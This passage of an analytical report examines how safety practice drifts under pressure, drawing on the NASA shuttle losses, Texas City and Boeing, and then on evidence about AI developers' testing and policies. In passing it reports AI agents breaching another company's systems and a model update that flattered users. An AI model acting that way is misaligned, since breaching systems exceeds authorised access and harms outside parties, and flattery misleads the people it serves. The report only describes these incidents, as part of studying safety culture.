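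She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a rule as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. At NASA, the departure concerned the rubber O-rings meant to keep hot gas from escaping at the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to these rings.

1. On the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded a ring. Engineers studied the damage and calculated that the joint could tolerate even more.
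2. NASA flew again. Its decision set a precedent, and engineers began to treat some erosion as expected.
3. When worse erosion appeared, they compared it with earlier erosion instead of with the original design. Each safe return widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.
4. The warnings became harder to read. Several good flights would follow a bad one, so a small repair seemed to have worked. Unusual damage looked unlikely to recur, and frequent damage looked routine.

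The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the second loss of a space shuttle, compares NASA's growing body of tolerated damage to an elastic waistband.

Money and schedules affected which problems NASA fixed. *NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, 2006) explains that the agency stopped flights for faults that could clearly destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. It would not spend the time and money to fully study a problem whose danger was uncertain and which the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Senior managers also relied on engineering groups for information. Once a group had judged the O-ring erosion acceptable, it passed that judgement upwards, and four levels of formal review confirmed it.

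When the joint failed to meet a requirement, managers signed a waiver, which the rules allowed. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the procedure might therefore have found little wrong. A developer's safety framework could weaken in the same way if its approvers granted one properly documented exception after another.

### How local practice leaves the written rules behind

Snook studied a case in which the written rules stayed strict but people stopped following them. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Snook called the underlying process practical drift. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* quotes him defining it as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures".

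When planners write rules for a whole operation, some of the rules prove awkward in practice, so each group adapts them to its own work. This causes little trouble while the groups seldom depend on one another. But each group still assumes that the others follow the written rules, which becomes dangerous when they suddenly have to work together.

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes how practice differed from the rules in the no-fly zone over Iraq. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. Commanders had made an exception for the helicopters, which flew to a town just inside the zone so often that waiting was impractical, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone, while the fighters switched to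 the one for aircraft inside it. The lead fighter pilot fired without first reporting the unidentified aircraft to the officer who was supposed to approve an attack.

Training added to the confusion. Eflein recounts in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* that the Air Force Secretary had written in 1993 that such missions needed no special training because briefings beforehand were sufficient. The fighter pilots had learned to recognise Army helicopters from photographs taken on the ground, although they would see them from above. None of the photographs showed a Black Hawk with the extra fuel tanks that made these two look more like Iraq's Russian-built helicopters.

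Snook concluded in *Friendly Fire* that the people involved had behaved much as one would expect. Leveson and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the commanders. The exception to the fighter sweep was official, and the overall commander testified that he had known about the helicopters' radio frequency and understood it to be a safety measure. So some of what looks like drift among pilots was their superiors' failure to tell one group what they had approved for another. The same thing could happen at an AI company if testers assume that engineers report every change to a model, while a manager has told the engineers not to report small ones.

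### How little a clean record proves

Compliance erodes more easily when people treat the absence of accidents as proof of safety. Suppose an AI developer skips its full safety tests whenever an update looks minor, and has done so 100 times without harm. The shortcut may be harmless, but even if it causes an accident in 1 of every 200 uses on average, the chance of getting through 100 independent uses without one is about 61% (0.995^100).

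A manager who started out thinking the shortcut was as likely to be harmless as not should therefore become only a little more confident that it is harmless. The clean record was certain if the shortcut is harmless and 61% likely if it isn't, so the probability that it is harmless is now 1 ÷ (1 + 0.61), or about 62%. The table shows how slowly this confidence should grow.

| Uses without an accident | Chance of this record if the true risk is 1 in 200 | How sure the manager should be that the shortcut is harmless |
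|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 53% |
| 100 | 61% | 62% |
| 300 | 22% | 82% |
| 600 | 5% | 95% |

Few people would feel so unsure after 100 successes in a row. The manager would also learn more by asking other teams. If ten teams had each taken the dangerous version of the shortcut 100 times, about six would have a perfect record, but the chance of all ten having one would be less than 1%. A company that collects its teams' accidents and near misses in one place can detect a risk that most of the teams can't see.

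NASA's managers drew too much comfort from a short record. According to *Reflections on safety*, an essay on OECD.AI by a former spacecraft engineer, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss, so someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have become only 56% confident in the managers' estimate. The shuttle programme eventually lost two spacecraft in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

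Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, objected that NASA treated successful flights with eroded O-ring seals as evidence of safety, even though the erosion meant that the equipment was not working as designed. Those flights were near misses and should have made managers more worried.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, learned that Challenger would launch the next morning in freezing weather. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and more hot gas had got past a seal on that flight than on any other. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, feared that cold, stiff rubber would be too slow to seal the joint. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

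NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the reasoning and asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour to confer. Boisjoly and another engineer argued their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the advice without polling the engineers.

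Lund later tried to explain to the Presidential Commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. Boisjoly had noticed the same reversal.

This change mattered so much because the evidence was weak. Weak evidence leads to a delay when engineers have to prove that a launch is safe, but to a launch when they have to prove that it is dangerous. Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger, and he had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved in the cold. A launch at 75°F had also let some gas through, so others could argue that temperature was not the cause. The evidence was weak partly because NASA had given tests of cold seals low priority once it had classed the erosion as acceptable.

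Participants disagreed about how much NASA's pressure had influenced Thiokol. Boisjoly thought his managers were under heavy pressure, while the manager who spoke of hats said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. NASA could have used a second launch window that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. That was still below Thiokol's limit, but managers who thought they were gambling with seven lives would presumably have waited a few hours. They probably believed the joint would hold. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing everyone aboard.

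The commission found that the officials with final authority had not known about Thiokol's objections, or that Mulloy had waived a launch restriction six times in a row. It concluded that they were highly unlikely to have gone ahead if they had known everything. Vaughan's research makes this less certain, because the same officials would also have heard that years of reviews had found the erosion acceptable.

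### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger and set up a central safety office. But the safety staff at each space centre still got their funding from the projects they were supposed to check, and later budget cuts reduced their numbers. Over the next 17 years NASA flew 87 missions without a major accident.

During that time NASA also accepted that insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle during launch, which the design did not allow. NASA expected to replace some of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles after every flight anyway, so from the first mission in 1981 it treated foam damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 an unusually large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this incident a lower classification than earlier ones and set the deadline for dealing with it after the next flight. They then postponed the deadline until after the following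 flight, which was Columbia's last.

In January 2003, foam struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the shuttle in orbit to assess the damage. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels, and asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" without telling them how. As with Challenger, the engineers had to prove that the spacecraft was unsafe, but they could not show that the damage was dangerous without the photographs.

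NASA was also under schedule pressure because it had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the chair of the mission's management team wanted to avoid delaying the next shuttle flight, for which she was also due to be a launch manager. The engineers had described their analysis of the foam strike as incomplete and uncertain, but a colleague left out these doubts when he summarised it for her team. Columbia broke up on re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

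The Columbia accident gives Vaughan's theory less independent support than it may seem to, because she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares it with Challenger. Still, Lund himself described the reversed burden of proof in his 1986 testimony, ten years before she published her book.

### Texas City

BP cut the budget of its Texas City refinery for years before the fatal explosion there in March 2005. After merging with the refinery's owner, Amoco, at the end of 1998, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, and it asked for another 25% cut in the 2005 budget. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that cost-cutting and production pressure had weakened safety at a site whose equipment was already in poor condition.

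The refinery's central training department shrank from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator for practising rare and dangerous jobs, such as restarting a unit. BP had also merged two control-room jobs, so one operator was watching three units on the day of the explosion.

The written startup procedure called for a low level of liquid at the bottom of a tall tower. Operators usually let it rise higher because too little liquid could damage other equipment, an understandable departure from the rule much like those Snook described. On 23 March they overfilled the tower. Their gauge could measure only about the bottom ten feet, and it wrongly showed the level falling while the liquid rose above 150 feet. Flammable liquid then poured out of an old vent stack and caught fire. BP had not replaced the stack after eight earlier releases from it.

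Managers could take reassurance from the refinery's injury rate, however, which in 2004 was the lowest in its history, even though accidents at the site killed three people that year. Such rates mostly count falls, cuts and strains, so a company can lower them by getting people to hold handrails and wear gloves while its pipes corrode. The risk of an explosion doesn't affect the rate until one happens. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker later found that BP had mistaken improving injury figures for evidence that it was controlling its more serious hazards.

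An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a fall in its chatbot's rate of offensive answers as evidence that the model was less likely to help with a cyberattack.

The investigators had good evidence that the cuts left the refinery with fewer trained people, but other companies have cut costs without such an accident. Measuring how much financial pressure raises the risk of an accident requires statistical studies of many companies, because one disaster can't show it.

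### Boeing

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new model without simulator training, and agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if that training was needed. A design change that required it would therefore cost Boeing money.

The 737 MAX handled differently from older 737s in some conditions, so Boeing added software that could push its nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing had pointed regulators to the system's successful use on a military tanker. But the tanker's version differed in important ways, including its use of two sensors,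 so its record was weak evidence about the airliner's version.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of approving the aircraft to Boeing employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, later published by a committee of the House of Representatives, 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of the software and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none had told the agency. In 2020 Congress made it illegal to interfere with these employees' work and gave the FAA a say in their appointment.

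Boeing's next serious failure came in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. Factory workers had opened the panel the previous September so that contractors could repair rivets, but nobody had created the record that Boeing required when staff removed a part. Inspectors relied on that record, so none of them checked whether workers had put the bolts back.

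In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the parts-removal procedure consistently. Only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had ever opened such a panel, and he was on holiday at the time. The board also found the procedure unclear. Boeing had struggled for at least ten years to get staff to follow it, and its attempts to fix this had failed. The FAA had missed the pattern in its inspections.

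The aircraft had made about 150 flights without the bolts before the panel came off. Better training would probably have helped, since almost nobody on the team had done the job before. But training would have worked poorly without a clearer procedure, and a supervisor would still have had to make sure staff followed it.

### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Investigators start from an accident and work backwards, so they notice the decisions that led to it. Every large organisation has waivers, overdue repairs and rules that staff ignore, and most of these never cause a disaster. Rasmussen pointed out that people practically never follow rules to the letter, so a violation is always easy to find after an accident. Investigators of the Black Hawk shootdown identified more than 130 mistakes. Nobody had a reason to search an ordinary day's flying in the same way, but doing so might have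 found dozens.

Vaughan warns against the "luxuries of retrospection" and tries to reconstruct what NASA's engineers knew at each point. The board that investigated Columbia disagreed with Feynman's comparison of NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. It said that people who play Russian roulette know they might die, whereas NASA's managers thought they were dealing with a minor problem.

But some people recognised the danger in advance and wrote it down. In July 1985, six months before Challenger's last flight, Boisjoly warned in a memo that failure of the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a full-time team to work on the problem. In early 2005 a safety plan at Texas City listed the risk of a death at the refinery within 12 to 18 months, and consultants who surveyed its workers reported an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident. A Boeing engineer asked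 in 2015 whether the new software would be vulnerable if a single sensor failed.

These documents show that the dangers could have been known, but not that managers could have told these warnings apart from others that came to nothing. NASA's list of critical parts was so long that each entry seemed less serious, and the Columbia board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam. A warning can also be right about the danger but wrong about the cause. In June 2018 a manager at Boeing's 737 factory, worried about exhausted workers and rushed production, wrote that he would hesitate to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. Two crashes followed within a year, but investigators blamed them mainly on the design of the software.

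Boisjoly's memo is stronger evidence than a general expression of fear, because he named the part, described what would happen if it failed, and proposed a remedy that NASA and Thiokol could have afforded. A company could measure how often such warnings are right by recording each one on the day it arrives, before anyone knows the outcome, and later counting how many came true.

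## Do financially pressed companies have more accidents?

Financially pressed companies have modestly more accidents in most industries that researchers have studied. American workplaces had roughly 5% to 15% more injuries when their owners were short of money or had only just met a profit forecast. Airline accidents also vary with profits, but US nuclear plants became no less safe after profit-seeking owners bought them. This contrast suggests that financial pressure harms safety most when a company does not bear the cost of failure soon or in full. None of these studies covers AI companies, but unlike the accounts of Texas City and Boeing, they include companies that were under the same pressure and had no accident.

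### Debt, cash and injuries

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw matched the accounts of 2,251 US companies with injury logs from about 25,000 of their workplaces between 2002 and 2009. Their main comparison was between different years at the same workplace, not between, say, a steel mill and an office. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), injuries the following year were 5.6% higher. At the average rate of about four injuries per 100 workers, that is roughly one extra injury a year for every 430 workers.

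Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits are hard to measure, and most companies don't even track the amount.

But poor managers might run up debts and also run dangerous factories. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- A 2004 law briefly let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
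- In the financial crisis, companies whose loans happened to fall due in 2008 struggled to replace them.
- Changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

In all three cases, injuries fell when cash increased and rose when it decreased. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that raising annual cash flow by one standard deviation, about 15% of assets, would cut injuries by 8% to 12%.

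The tax change provides the most convincing evidence of the three events, because the companies that gained from it had almost the same injury trend beforehand as the companies they were compared with. The two groups' trends already differed before the financial crisis, and the oil test involved only 19 companies. In the ordinary year-to-year comparison, a workplace's injuries rose with its owner's debt but did not vary with the owner's cash. Still, a rival explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three unrelated events. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also found that injuries increased after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs.

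### Companies that just meet their forecasts

Stock-market analysts publish forecasts of a company's profits, and investors tend to punish a company that falls short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, used injury records from 868 US companies between 2002 and 2011 to compare companies that met or barely beat the forecast with those that missed it or beat it comfortably. About one worker in 24 was hurt in a year at the companies that only just met or beat the forecast, against one in 27 at the others, a difference of about 12%. After adjusting for other factors, their estimates of the difference range from 5% to 15%.

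*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) traces the extra injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Such cuts typically fall on training and maintenance.

Strong sales can't easily explain the pattern. If busy factories produced both more profit and more injuries, the companies that comfortably beat their forecasts should have had the most injuries, and they didn't. The main doubt is that Caskey and Ozel inferred pressure from where profits ended up relative to forecasts, and never observed it directly. Some companies land just above a forecast by luck, while others push their staff harder and miss anyway, which puts them in the comparison group. Both errors would tend to make the effect look smaller than it is. On the other hand, managers who are skilled at hitting forecasts may neglect safety even in years when no forecast is at risk.

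Both studies count ordinary workplace injuries, so they are good evidence that money affects everyday safety but much weaker evidence about catastrophes. Injury rates can be low before a major accident, as they were at the Texas City refinery, which had its lowest rate on record the year before it exploded.

### Airlines, profits and targets

Airline accidents are closer to the kind of failure that matters here. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the yearly accidents of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs). She used the previous year's margin so that the cost of a crash could not distort the profit figure. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. In the early 1980s, that would have lowered the accident rate from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

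Rose's basic estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from about 15% fewer accidents to very slightly more. The effect became larger and more precise when she compared each airline only with itself over time, which counts against the idea that good managers simply produce both profit and safety. It seemed to come from the smaller airlines. Profit had no clear effect on accidents at the six largest, perhaps because these airlines were watched more closely by regulators or could borrow more easily in a bad year.

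Peter Madsen (2013) found instead that airlines were most likely to have accidents when their profits were close to a target based on their own recent performance. According to his university, BYU, he studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. The chance of an accident was 7% lower for each 10% that an airline's profits were above or below its target. The pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents.

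If Madsen is right, that could explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. Higher profits would bring more accidents among airlines below their targets and fewer among those above them. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously trades safety for a target, and thinks that people unknowingly take more risks to reach a goal. His data can't confirm this, since they cover profits and accidents but not decisions. Many of the accidents were also minor, such as a baggage cart hitting a plane.

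Caskey and Ozel found much the same peak near the target, in different industries and with a different kind of target. So a rich company slightly behind its goal may be under more dangerous pressure than a poor one with no hope of reaching it. INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious* describes research in which less profitable airlines responded more strongly to safety goals, apparently because another accident could put them out of business. But that research measured what airlines did about safety, by tracking aircraft purchases and sales, and not how many accidents followed.

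Companies can also be under pressure when they are making more money. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that American mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules when metal prices jumped, although they were earning more. Injuries and violations fell when mines received extra cash without their output becoming more valuable. Lack of money therefore harmed safety, but the earnings a mine would lose by slowing down during a boom had a larger effect.

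### Why nuclear plants did not get worse

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with the others, before and after the sales. Fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and unplanned changes in power all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

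Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors, they found a much smaller improvement, which was indistinguishable from chance once they left out 2008 and 2009. It therefore seems safer to conclude that the sales did no visible harm than that they made reactors safer. Even this would surprise anyone who expects profit to erode safety, because the plants were also running more of the time. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and mergers were associated with a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors stopped less often and for shorter periods.

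Hausman's explanation is that a company loses a great deal of money when its reactor is idle. Once a company has built a reactor, running it is much cheaper than running the coal or gas plants it competes with, so each hour of operation is very profitable. A safety fault that forces a long shutdown stops that profit immediately. The old utilities lost less from a shutdown, because regulators set their prices to cover their costs.

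In an invented example, a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs. A one-day shutdown costs the owner $720,000, and a 30-day shutdown costs $21.6 million. The owner is considering two safety measures, each costing $1 million.

| | Replacing worn pumps | Strengthening the containment building |
|---|---|---|
| What it prevents | A 30-day shutdown | A disaster costing $200 billion |
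| Reduction in the chance of that event | 10 percentage points | 1 in 100,000 |
| Value if the owner bore the whole loss | $2.16 million | $2 million |
| Most the owner could actually lose | $21.6 million | $10 billion |
| Value to the owner | $2.16 million | $100,000 |

Both measures are worth about twice their price, but an owner interested only in profit would buy the pumps and leave the building as it is. Hausman has the same reservation about her own findings, because nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly and limited liability means that the owner would not pay for all the damage. She also thinks the result depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and that it might not hold for a plant about to close, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

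### Who pays, and when

Caskey and Ozel provide the most direct evidence that it matters who pays for injuries. American employers buy insurance against injuries to their workers, and in some states the premium depends more on a company's own claims than in others. Companies that just met a forecast had more injuries, and this link was stronger where premiums depended less on a company's own claims. It was also stronger where unions were weak and where companies did little business with the government, which can refuse contracts to employers with poor safety records. These places and companies differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

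Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that an injury costs the company about $99,000 in lost value, though they advise treating this figure with caution. Companies short of cash apparently let injuries rise despite this cost, probably because cutting the training budget saves money this year, while the injuries and the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs come later.

This condition broadly fits the studies, but it was proposed after the results were known, and it has exceptions. A crash quickly costs an airline a lot of money, yet Rose found more accidents at less profitable airlines. The research INSEAD describes suggests that small airlines near bankruptcy become more careful, even though they may have little left to lose. The condition also assumes that managers know roughly how likely a failure is. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid two crashes, but those reasons offered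 no protection while its managers believed the aircraft was safe.

### How far this applies to AI developers

No comparable study of AI developers is known. The companies are few and young, and they have no shared accident record like the injury logs or the airline data. Applying the condition to them is therefore an inference.

Release races fit this pattern well, because a developer that launches ahead of a rival gains customers within days, while a dangerous ability that its testers missed may do no damage for months. The metal mines are probably a better comparison than the indebted factories, because a developer can have plenty of money and still find each week of delay very expensive. A known launch date or a rival's benchmark score could also work like the targets in Madsen's study, in which case developers would be most tempted to trim tests when they are close to meeting it.

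Harm from AI can also fall on outsiders. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer first, and they may never learn which model the criminal used. In the worst imaginable cases, the damage could exceed the value of everything the developer owns, as in the reactor example.

Concern for reputation can counter the pressure to cut safety work when users can see the fault. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within a week because users complained at once, and an offline model, like an idle reactor, earns nothing. This suggests that a developer under financial pressure will keep checking for faults that annoy customers and cut back first on tests for rare misuse that customers never see.

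Liability is less reliable. Families and users have sued OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT, so developers can't assume that outsiders will bear every loss. But a court case takes years, and plaintiffs must show that the model caused the harm. The fines in California's law are small compared with a large developer's revenue.

A stock-market listing could make an AI developer more or less safe. It would expose the developer to pressure to meet quarterly forecasts, which Caskey and Ozel studied. However, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, especially where internal oversight was weak, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Those analysts could ask about injury rates, but analysts who follow an AI developer have no equivalent measure to ask about.

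## Have commercial pressures weakened safety work at AI developers?

Commercial pressure has probably weakened some safety work at OpenAI, where staff have described rushed tests and a senior manager has acknowledged much shorter release cycles. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made some of their written promises depend on what competitors do. But both companies held back models in late 2026, and outsiders can't tell how much safety work either would have done under less pressure. Almost all the evidence in this section comes from these two companies, and the rest comes from other AI developers.

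| Kind of evidence | Weight it deserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by staff, mostly after leaving | Moderate for specific facts, low for overall verdicts | People who speak out are not typical |
| Reported testing times | Moderate | Anonymous sources, and a shorter test is not always a worse one |
| Written policies and internal memos | High for what managers decided, low for what staff then did | A company may never use a clause it has written |
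| Delays, cancelled launches and staff transfers | Fairly high that they happened, low for their effect on safety | The companies supply most of the dates and figures |

### What staff have said

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Outsiders can't check that judgement, but he also wrote, more specifically, that the team had recently been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team. A shortage would have slowed the team's research, because researchers need computing power to run experiments. OpenAI could settle the point by publishing how much the team received.

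OpenAI dissolved the team once its leaders had left. By August, Fortune (2024) could name eight more safety researchers who had gone.

David Robinson quit OpenAI in October 2026 and called its culture "broken" in an essay for The Atlantic. He had overseen the safety reports on 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI, as it sprints between launches, is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

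Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models and improving the safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports, and pointed to recent ones, such as when OpenAI's agents breached the AI startup Hugging Face. The practice can reveal some faults quickly, as when users exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but it is a bad way to discover a fault that does irreversible harm the first time, or one that users never notice.

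Iterative deployment is also partly intended to make AI safe, so some of what Robinson dislikes might continue even if OpenAI had no competitors.

Robinson wrote that he had met no colleagues from aviation safety or reactor operations. OpenAI might employ such people, but he worked on safety there for three and a half years without meeting them, so they can't have had much part in writing its launch reports. He wants AI companies to hire them. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also thought he should have stayed and fought for a change of approach, but found this next to impossible at the company's pace.

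OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was ensuring that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Those measures may well help, but they don't address Robinson's complaint about pace, because the company did not say staff would get more time before a launch.

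Other accounts are less detailed. Employees who spoke to Wired in August 2026 described pressure to ship. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, saying he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". That phrase could refer to money, speed or something else, and his letter also discussed crises beyond AI.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

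People who resign and publish their reasons are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy, and those who think the tests are adequate rarely say so publicly. But unhappy staff may keep quiet to protect their careers or shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put former employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company.

These two effects work in opposite directions, so the number of public resignations is a poor measure of how many staff are worried. Suppose five of a company's 200 safety staff resign in protest. That could happen if 20 of them (10%) think the company is careless and a quarter of those resign, or if 120 (60%) think so and only one in 24 resigns.

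People who leave also judge their employers by different standards. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI, puts the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a similar prediction. Someone who thinks the risk is that high could reasonably consider any developer reckless, even one whose testing had improved every year.

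Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, which suggests he objected more to OpenAI's priorities than to building frontier AI. However, he now works for a competitor of the company he criticised.

The specific claims deserve more trust than the verdicts. Leike and Robinson left more than two years apart and did different jobs, yet both described product launches getting ahead of safety work. Robinson must have known what Leike had said, so the two accounts are not fully independent, but he also had his own experience of 12 launches to draw on.

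### How long the tests took

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week before launching it that May. Employees told the newspaper that, before the tests began, the company had set the launch date and invited staff to a party to celebrate. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach.

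In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months previously. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

That reply could be right. Suppose each new approach has a 1% chance of revealing a model's dangerous ability, and testers can try four approaches a day.

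| Testing time | Approaches tried | Chance of finding the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 | 18% |
| 20 days, the period the EU code suggests | 80 | 55% |
| 120 days | 480 | 99% |
| 5 days with 20 times as many approaches a day | 400 | 98% |

Automation compensates for almost all of the lost time in this example, but only because each automated attempt is assumed to be as original as a human one. A program that runs 400 variations on last year's attacks may reveal little more than the first 20 did. Testers also need time to read the results. The reports are therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI's tests got shorter, but weaker evidence that they got worse.

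In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, confirmed the faster pace in a memo to staff. He wrote that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because the company was training models much faster and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". The memo, quoted in AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, also announced that safety and research would merge under one vice president, who reports to Chen. Chen had no obvious reason to exaggerate the strain on his own organisation, so his memo is better evidence of production pressure than a critic's account would be.

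The merger could help or harm safety work. Safety staff who sit closer to the researchers may hear about problems earlier. But their superiors are also responsible for research progress, and the EU code says the executive who monitors risk should have no such responsibility. NASA's safety staff had a comparable problem because their funding came from the projects they checked.

### Promises that depend on competitors

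OpenAI's 2025 framework says that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sums up the clause as permission to cut corners when someone else does, but these conditions make it stricter than that. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception, because the company reasoned that its model would add little danger if the other developer's was already available.

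That reasoning is sound for one company acting alone, but it works badly if every developer adopts it, because each can then cite the least careful of the others to justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it stay ahead of the competitor on safety would slow this decline but not prevent it. The clauses show that managers expected competition to put pressure on safeguards, but they don't show that either company has lowered any.

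Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its policy. The original 2023 version had committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The new version no longer makes that promise unconditionally, and it separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests could not clearly show whether a model had reached a danger level, and that some of the strongest security measures might be impossible without help from governments, which had done less than it had hoped. In return, it promised regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public safety roadmap whose goals it can revise, as Exame's *Dona do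 Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) notes.

The problem with the tests was real, and the new reports give outsiders more to read. But only the first reason explains why a pause should depend on competitors, and that reason would equally suit a company that mainly feared losing customers. The policy revision is therefore strong evidence that competition changed a rule, but it doesn't show whether the people who changed it were thinking about safety or revenue. They may not have separated the two.

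### Delays and a cancelled launch

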